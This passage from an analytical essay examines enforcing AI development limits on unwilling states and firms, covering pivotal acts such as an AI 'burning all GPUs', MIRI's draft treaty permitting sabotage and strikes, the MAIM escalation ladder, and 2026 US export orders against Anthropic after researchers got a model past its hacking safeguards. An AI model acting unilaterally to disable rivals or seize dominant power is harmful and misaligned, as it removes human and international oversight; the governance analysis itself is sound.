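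A specification containing only prohibitions would still leave the enforcer with choices. The enforcer could prevent a catastrophic training run by closing all the world's large data centres, or only its rivals'. Both plans might satisfy the specification, but the second would leave the enforcer with the most powerful AI in the world.

The specification could include a rule about consent. Dalrymple wants the system to respect boundaries at various scales. Kolly and Segerie explain that such a system could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because treating cancer would mean interfering inside a person's body. If the boundaries also protected a state's computers, the system could not disable them without the state's permission. An enforcer would want the system to stop states that refuse permission, and this rule would prevent it from doing so.

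Even if the system worked perfectly and did nothing except prevent catastrophes, people could still object that the enforcer had no right to use it on them. Israel's two-minute raid on Osirak was precise and limited by the standards of military action, but it killed four people. If Israel had been able to prove that its bombs would kill nobody, that would have answered the complaint about the deaths. China and Mexico would still have said that Iraq had not attacked anyone, and the IAEA would still have said that Israel had bombed a reactor under inspection.

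A proof about the enforcer's system also does not show whether the target is dangerous. Israel's case depended on Iraq's intentions and on the failure of other means, and a proof that the aircraft would hit the right building would not have established either. Similarly, an AI proven to disable only the data centre it is aimed at could still be aimed at a harmless one.

The argument is more persuasive in an emergency. If a laboratory were hours from releasing a system that was almost certain to kill millions of people, few would insist that the enforcer get the laboratory's permission first. But the urgency would justify the action, as it does under the *Caroline* standard for self-defence, and the proof would only make the action safer. Most AI projects that an enforcer might want to stop would be less clear cases.

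Proof may be more useful for obtaining governments' consent than for doing without it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that safety guarantees could help parties that don't trust one another to cooperate, because each can audit the guarantees independently. A government worried about spying might accept an AI inspector that provably reported only whether the government had kept the rules. It would still have to check that the proof covered the system actually running in its data centres.

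### Acting alone or through many institutions

AI safety researchers were arguing about unilateral action before Dalrymple published his plan. Yudkowsky had written that no AI weak enough to be harmless could stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example of an act powerful enough to stop them was burning all GPUs, the chips that AI developers use.

Critch agrees about the power required, and sees it as a reason not to give one institution the whole job. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that a laboratory known to be planning such an act would frighten other laboratories, which might take more risks as they rushed to carry out their own version first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might someday leave with a copy of the AI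 and use it against the company.

With a pivotal process, the world could change gradually. Critch accepts that coordinating many institutions would be hard, but he thinks this approach is safer and more practical. It would also rest more on prior agreement, because each state could decide what to install on its own territory.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting governments to act together. Governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Wentworth considered banning it a much easier problem than limiting AI, since everyone knows what a plague looks like and no huge industry backs the research. He thought aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing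 for how others would react.

Wentworth gave no calculation for this estimate, and it is a very strong claim. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, so even if acting alone were certain to succeed, the chance of success through governments would be only 1 per cent. Someone who thought an international agreement had a 5 per cent chance could not accept his estimate.

Much also depends on what counts as success. Another participant in the discussion asked what the laboratory would do after destroying the chips, since governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. On this view, the laboratory would need to be able to defend itself against armies and might end up governing. Wentworth agreed that burning the GPUs once would not be enough and that something would have to stop people from making more. Osirak raises the same difficulty, because Iraq put far more people and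 money into its nuclear programme after the raid.

Critch answered Wentworth that an institution would have to spend years preparing for a pivotal act, and that the preparations would cause fear even if the act never took place. This seems right for a large, visible project, but it is less clear for a laboratory that develops a powerful AI for other reasons and only then considers using it against its rivals.

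Yudkowsky replied with a series of questions about Critch's example, the worldwide network of devices that would shut down rogue AI. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had written about burning GPUs to acknowledge frankly that such plans are frightening. He added that a plan can seem less frightening just because it is vague.

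The question is fair, and it applies even to a process with many willing participants. Critch has also said that humanity should have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, including when an irresponsible country is developing AI unsafely. He objects to AI laboratories planning this. If 180 countries install the devices and ten refuse, the 180 can leave the ten alone and accept the risk, refuse to trade with them, or use force. If they use force, the process is much the same as an act for those ten.

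Another commenter defended keeping pivotal acts as an option. They argued that a project that refuses to take drastic action is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but the world is not safer if someone else causes one. The commenter feared that extra steps and participants would slow the most careful developers while the careless ones carried on. This is a good reason to compare the risks of both approaches, but it doesn't show that the careful developers would be the ones to act, since a reckless laboratory could use the same reasoning about its competitors.

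### A draft treaty that allows force

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, answers Yudkowsky's question in detail. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft agreement doesn't depend on formally verified AI, but a coalition could use such a system for much of the monitoring and sabotage it provides for.

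Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to try. These actions include cyber-attacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The target can be a member or a non-member. Except in emergencies, the member taking action must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

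The proposed treaty would limit these actions much more than the Begin doctrine limited Israel's. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must avoid harming civilians where practical. The attacker may not use it to change a government or take territory, and must publish a statement of what it is attacking and when it will stop. The paper argues that spelling this out strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely than leaving the threat of force unstated.

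Members would therefore agree in advance that the others might attack them, and would even promise not to retaliate against an action that follows the rules. This is much closer to consent than anything Iraq gave before Osirak. But Article 103 of the UN Charter puts a state's Charter obligations above those under any other treaty, so members could not give one another a wider right to use force than the Charter allows.

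For non-members, the draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. It calls this self-defence "pre-emptive", but a member could act when someone was about to start developing superintelligence, possibly years before it threatened anybody. Under the usual definitions, that is a preventive strike. Israel made a similar argument when it treated the completion of a reactor as its deadline for acting. The draft's precedents include Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran.

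Authorization is also weak, because a member needs nobody's approval before it acts and the coalition's Executive Council only reviews the action afterwards. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), this council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide unanimously. Either could then presumably block a finding against itself, even though they are the members most able to carry out such attacks.

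*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text, would spread this power more widely. It comes from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. It proposes a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. Each would have one vote and most decisions would need only a majority, so the great powers could not veto a judgement against themselves.

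The same text makes it much easier to justify an attack, because it would treat any unauthorized AI development above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company outside the treaty could not defend itself by showing that it wanted to build an ordinary commercial product. The nuclear equivalent would be to treat every unapproved research reactor above a certain size as a bomb programme.

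MIRI's agreement sets its training limit at 10²⁴ operations. According to Epoch AI data that MIRI cites, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that has been free to download since January 2025, took about four times as many. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. That is a reasonable policy for states that accept it, but a poor basis for bombing one that doesn't, because the target might only be repeating what companies elsewhere had already done safely.

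The MIRI team hopes that force would seldom be necessary. It expects a coalition with both superpowers to attract nearly every other country, and its post about states that stay out describes the incentives to join. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay less of the cost. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips, and members might ban outsiders' AI services from their markets. States are generally free to withhold their own goods and trade, as most of these measures do, but not to sabotage other states' prohibited research, which the post also mentions.

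North Korea and Iran, which MIRI calls good examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue a forbidden technology, are not encouraging precedents. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and after the attacks on Iran, inspectors lost track of its highly enriched uranium. A coalition that believed even one failure would kill everyone would need a much better record.

The team itself questions the comparison with non-proliferation. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the team's proposed agreement is more like a military alliance between rivals against a common enemy, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Non-proliferation lets a few countries keep a weapon that most are denied, whereas the agreement would stop everybody, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The team also expects some governments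 and companies to want superintelligence so much that nobody could deter them, and the coalition would then have to defeat their efforts.

This helps explain why the United States and China might cooperate despite their rivalry, but it doesn't give them the wartime Allies' right to use force. Germany and Japan had already attacked other countries, whereas a state that trains a large model has attacked no one, and its government may sincerely believe the model is safe. The MIRI team's own paper reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. A government could accept that figure and still think its own project was safe.

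A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and get rid of its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. This would close the gap that let North Korea leave the NPT and keep its plants. Under the proposal, members could also install switches in one another's data centres, so that each could permanently shut down the others' chips.

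A state that left the AI agreement would remain subject to Protective Actions. The paper cites Resolution 1718, in which the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test, even though North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. But the Council's power over North Korea came from the UN Charter, which North Korea had not left. A state that left the AI agreement would withdraw its consent to being attacked, and the other members would still claim the right to attack it.

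## How constrained states would see enforcement

A government facing an enforcer has to consider what the enforcer could do to it as well as what the enforcer has promised, because promises depend on who is in office. The United States agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran under one president and left it under the next. An AI system that could find and disable every large data centre in a country could probably also disable its banks or air defences if the system's owners gave it a different specification.

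An enforcer with a formally verified system could offer a proof along with its promise. Even an enemy could check part of this, because a proof checker is a fairly small program. China could write its own and run an American proof through it, and the checker would reject the proof if it contained a false step.

China would still have to check that the system in the American data centre was the one the proof covered, and that the United States would not replace it a month later or keep an unverified one in reserve. That would require inspecting the United States, and few enforcing states would allow such inspections.

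China would also need to read the specification and the world model, since a rival would have written both. But a world model good enough to plan sabotage would include the weaknesses in China's computer systems, and China could fix them after reading it. Inspections in Iraq raised the same conflict between transparency and security, but here the enforcer also has secrets to protect.

### A worked example

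In a hypothetical case, a state has an advanced AI programme and thinks that a rival may strike it. The state can carry on openly and hope that the rival doesn't strike, hide the programme, race to finish it, or accept an agreement that limits it.

| Choice | Value if the rival behaves well | Value if the rival behaves badly |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (no strike) | 10 (strike) |
| Hide or race | 30 | 30 |
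| Accept an agreement | 60 (rival keeps it) | 10 (rival breaks it) |

If p is the chance of a strike on a state that waits, and q is the chance that the rival keeps an agreement, the average values are

waiting = 100(1 − p) + 10p = 100 − 90p,

agreement = 60q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 50q.

Waiting is worth 100 − 90p, where p is the chance of a strike, and hiding is worth 30, so hiding is better than waiting when a strike is more than about 78 per cent likely. The agreement is better than hiding when the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to keep it. But if the chance of a strike is 50 per cent, waiting is worth 55, and the agreement is better than waiting only when the rival is more than 90 per cent likely to keep it. A state that would choose a fairly doubtful agreement over hiding may therefore refuse a good one because it prefers to wait and risk a strike.

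If a strike is less than about 44 per cent likely, waiting is worth more to the state than even an agreement that its rival is certain to keep. The rival might therefore make its threats more frightening. If a strike becomes 80 per cent likely, waiting is worth only 28, and the state should accept any agreement for which q, the chance that the rival keeps it, is above 40 per cent. However, the same threats may convince the state that its rival means to attack whatever the state does. If q falls to 35 per cent, the agreement is worth 27.5, which is less than waiting, so the state hides.

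A proof about the enforcer's system could help or hurt the target, depending on what it covers. Suppose the enforcer proves that the system will damage only the data centre it is aimed at. Each strike would do less harm, but the target could still be worse off if the proof made the enforcer readier to act. For example, if the target has 100 without a strike, and the proof raises what it has left after a strike from 10 to 20 but raises the chance of a strike from 50 to 80 per cent, the value of waiting falls from 55 to 36.

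A proof that the system cannot act against a state that keeps the agreement would be more useful. If the target believed the proof and q rose from 70 to 95 per cent, the agreement's value to the target would rise from 45 to 57.5. That would make the agreement slightly better than waiting if the chance of a strike were 50 per cent.

The example leaves out the chance that the rival discovers a hidden programme, which would make hiding less attractive. It also leaves out accidents caused by racing, which could hurt other countries too.

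### China and chips that others could track

China has already had to decide how far to trust a rival's hardware. On 31 July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, over the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. It asked Nvidia to explain these "backdoor safety risks" and submit documents. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

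The regulator's suspicion came partly from what Americans had said. According to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), some American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts had discussed Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology. The complaint concerned what somebody might do with the chips, not a past shutdown. The regulator may have had other motives, since China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But if its concern was sincere, it was judging the United States by what the United States could do, and a company's denial could not settle the matter.

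The lawmakers' idea became the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that would require checks on the location of advanced chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, exported chips would need a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The Commerce Department would choose the method, which could be location signals or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move smuggled chips first.

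These checks would resemble the inspections that nuclear exporters carried out before the IAEA existed. A customer who disliked them could refuse to buy. But the United States is China's military rival as well as a seller, and the bill provides no neutral agency to act as an intermediary.

In July 2026 American lawmakers prepared to add this bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology. Liu objected to the restrictions as a whole, so the H20 dispute is better evidence of how China sees monitored chips.

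Three chip bills cleared their last obstacle to joining the defence bill on 3 December, when the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved the plan. One of them would bar sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

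On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's best chips by the hour in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. This had been legal until then, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

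China's foreign ministry called US chip export restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but asked to resolve the dispute through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

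Refusing to sell chips is much milder coercion than threatening an air raid. The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction is stronger than the one about coercion. Companies in five other countries now face restrictions because of what their Chinese customers might do, although nobody has accused those countries of building dangerous AI. Controlling computing power everywhere would constrain many more states in this way.

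### What governments asked for in 2026

China says it wants international rules for AI. In Geneva in July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, its ambassador Jia Guide said that the UN should be the main channel and that countries should focus on building capacity. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being "coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). A scheme run by an American-led coalition would not meet that standard, but a UN inspectorate might. Jia did not propose an inspectorate in the remarks that Xinhua reported.

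Others in Geneva mostly asked for access to the technology. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted access extended to the billions of people who have none, and said that any agreement must be "worthy of global trust". Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that representatives of governments, companies and universities also stressed closing the digital divide and cooperating on technology. These requests resemble the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology more than its inspections. An AI treaty that offered poorer countries only inspections would give them little reason to join.

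Many of those countries would also struggle to judge an enforcer's proof. Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the meeting that countries of the Global South generally lack capacity in technical evaluation, safety auditing and standard-setting, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026). A government without its own experts would have to rely on someone else's assessment, and might again have to take a great power's word for it. Song heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and these accounts of the meeting come from Chinese state media, so they are only indirect evidence of what developing countries want.

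The United States is the country best placed to enforce limits on AI, but it has also been the most openly opposed to accepting them. On 19 November President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) notes that he has often warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China.

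Trump spoke three days after his government restricted other countries' access to chips. The NPT is unequal too, but its five nuclear-weapon states at least promised to negotiate disarmament. Governments that face American chip controls have received no comparable promise about American AI.

At the same summit, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. China's account of the meeting describes no specific mechanism for this, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

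The two governments have agreed on smaller things. In September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A channel could help prevent a strike caused by a misunderstanding, but it doesn't let either country inspect or limit the other's AI.

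### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If the great powers won't accept inspection, they may try to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

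Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens every other country. If it loses control of the system, they are all in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Its rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished. Each state knows this, so it has a reason not to make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, without any treaty.

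The methods form a ladder of escalation:

1. Spies learn about the project from staff, their devices and their workplace messages.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training run, much as Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges.
3. Open cyber-attacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre or its power plant.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

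Hendrycks and colleagues expect that physical attacks would seldom be necessary, but they also think a state could not easily protect itself against them. Data centres above ground have no reliable defence against hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

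To keep deterrence stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states tell one another what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. It also recommends that states let rivals see enough to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. One suggestion is an AI inspector that examines code on site and reports only whether the facility is building a destabilizing model.

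Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) applies the reasoning behind the Osirak strike to both sides. Each great power enforces limits on the other without its consent, and is constrained in the same way. A country that lacks the means to sabotage others is constrained but cannot enforce limits itself.

The theory also implies that a single state, or a small coalition, would have trouble building a verified-AI enforcer. Outsiders would probably see a system able to stop everyone else's AI as a bid for permanent dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this objection to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, arguing that China would not wait quietly to accept American terms. They expect that a rival may disable any project it considers an unacceptable risk. Verifying the enforcer would prevent this only if every capable rival believed the proof, so the builders would do better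 to include them from the start.

Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how vulnerable a large, well-funded, state-backed project would be to cyber-attack. If such projects learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that states may drift into threatening one another with sabotage, but points out that this would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

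That visibility would be hard to get, because states would have to judge whether a training run was about to give a rival dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. In the worked example, a state hides its project when it thinks a strike is more than 78 per cent likely. For MAIM to work, dangerous projects must face a risk that high and harmless ones a low risk. If the attacker can't tell them apart, states have the same reason to hide harmless projects, and the attacker then sees even less.

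The nuclear record doesn't show that states would carry out threats to attack a great power. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when Israel or the United States bombed them. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States didn't do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Both countries now have nuclear weapons, so it would be far more dangerous for either to bomb the other's data centres.

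### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026 drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and apps and digital services there went down. The attacks also damaged a site in Bahrain. In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies in the region, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026) reports that on 21 July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but that CNBC could not confirm the claim.

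By mid-September Amazon could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the Emirates, and customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). This confirms serious damage, but not that the July missiles caused it.

Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report, describes Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres, like its strikes on refineries, as part of a strategy of answering military force with economic damage. The attacks were not meant to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blames Washington for treating investment in the centres as a test of loyalty and then giving them military uses.

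The attacks support the claim that large data centres are hard to defend, since drones were enough to do the damage. They don't show that destroying data centres stops the work done in them, because Amazon's customers could move their work elsewhere. A company in the middle of a huge training run would find moving harder, but it could resume from a saved copy if it had enough chips at another site.

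There is little public evidence of what governments concluded from this. The Emirates and Bahrain have the most obvious reason to reconsider, because the attacks hit their territory in a conflict mainly between other countries. A state that hosts one power's AI can become a target for that power's rivals, even if it has no AI programme of its own.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

An enforcer can also offer a rival benefits in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager examine when a country that leads in AI could persuade another to stop racing by sharing some of its discoveries. They base the idea on the NPT, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy.

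Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown level of knowledge, a state reaches "transformative AI". The first to get there gains a lasting benefit, while the other suffers a lasting loss. Ordinary discoveries along the way are also valuable, especially when only one state has them.

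In the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to what they would have done without it, which usually means racing. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

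Paying the laggard in money works less well than sharing technology. A laggard paid all at once could keep the money and resume racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once the laggard could no longer catch up, and the laggard, expecting this, would refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

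Whether the two sides can reach a deal depends partly on the size of the gap between them. If ordinary discoveries aren't worth much, a laggard that is far enough behind will either give up without a deal or accept one. If they are worth more and the stakes of reaching transformative AI are high, a deal may be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of the model's examples, both sides cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race because it might win. With a lead of three or more, the leader stops sharing because it expects to win anyway. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the two sides won't reach a deal whatever the gap.

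*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a related model, which suggests that close races can be especially dangerous. In the model, a highly hostile laggard just behind the leader may cut corners and gamble on a risky technology. A laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, won't use the technology unless it catches up.

American chip controls are the opposite of the bargain, since they withhold technology to keep China behind. In the model, a wider gap can make a lagging state give up, but only if ordinary AI is not worth pursuing for its own sake. AI already has so many commercial and military uses that China would probably keep working on it however far behind it was. A wider gap could then reduce the United States' reason to offer a deal without giving China a reason to stop.

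The bargain also requires a large concession from the laggard, which has to let its rival reach transformative AI first. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard accepts because it would probably lose the race anyway and is better off with the shared technology. A government that expected the winner to dominate it might look for an alternative. The model's laggard can only choose whether to do research, but a real one could also sabotage the leader. That threat would give the leader a reason to share even when it was too far ahead to fear losing the race.

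## How constrained firms would see enforcement

States sign treaties and then make the companies on their territory carry out the obligations. An AI developer could therefore be bound by a limit it never agreed to, even if its government agreed freely. The developer could lobby before its government signed, and afterwards it could try to move to a country outside the treaty, which is one reason such a treaty would need many members.

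### How safeguards reach a nuclear company

Safeguards agreements create rights and duties for a state and the IAEA, as the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* explains. But the people who measure the fuel usually work for a power company or fuel manufacturer. INFCIRC/153, the template for these agreements, therefore requires each state to run a national system of accounting and control. Operators keep records and report to a national authority, which passes the information to the IAEA. In the European Union, operators report to the European Commission.

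An operator that keeps false records answers to its own country's regulator and courts. If it thinks the inspectors are asking for too much, it has to persuade its government to complain, because only the state can take the IAEA to arbitration.

INFCIRC/153 still gives operators some protection. It limits inspection time, protects commercial secrets and requires the IAEA to avoid undue interference in the running of a plant. A state can ask inspectors to study an especially sensitive design on the state's premises, so that the documents never go to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna.

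During the NPT negotiations, manufacturers in West Germany and other non-nuclear-weapon states feared that inspection would cost them money and expose their secrets while their American rivals escaped it. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA as well. All five nuclear-weapon states later made voluntary agreements of this kind, but the IAEA inspects only a few of the plants they offer, so the burden is still far from equal.

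### What a firm can fairly ask for

An AI developer could reasonably ask for much the same treatment. It should be able to read the rules before it spends money on a model, and get notice before anyone applies them. Officials should keep its secrets, an independent body should hear its appeals, and its competitors should face the same rules.

Giving notice is harder in AI because a developer could use a week's warning to copy a dangerous model or finish training it, whereas a power station can do little in that time. An emergency order might fairly take effect at once if the developer could get a hearing within days. Officials may also have to hide a security flaw from the public until it is fixed, but that doesn't justify hiding it from the developer.

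A government can restrict one company's model but not another's and still treat both companies equally, if it applies the same test to each.

### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

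The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

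Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare, a legal publication, says these letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. The department has often used them to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

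Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

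Neither power is likely to cover access to a model over the internet, because the user receives answers, not the model's weights. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

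The government could reply that foreigners can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Under the export rules, showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for the suit to stop.

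### What set it off and how it ended

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The government blamed the company's conduct, and Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a senior official's view that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

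Even if the official was right about Anthropic, the procedure met almost none of the demands a firm could reasonably make. The department had published no standard for when a bypass of a model's safeguards justifies withdrawing the model. It gave almost no notice and offered only spoken evidence, so Anthropic had little to appeal against. The secrecy did little for the company and mainly kept other developers from learning what the government would not tolerate, until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

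Whether the government singled Anthropic out is less clear. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, after it refused to drop contract terms against their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute gave the administration a motive, and Just Security found it unclear why other companies' models had not faced the same action. But the Amazon report concerned Anthropic's model, so the government also had a reason to start with it.

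The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. But like South Korea when it cancelled its reprocessing plant, Anthropic was negotiating with a government that could do it much greater harm.

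### The request to OpenAI

No one has reported that OpenAI received an order. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman on 24 June about the company's next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI released the model only to customers the government had cleared.

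OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems. Government experts did more testing, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied the government had approved the launch, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing.

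The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government was in practice approving releases. That seems right. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. Such a request may even leave a company with fewer remedies than an order would, because there is no decision to challenge in court.

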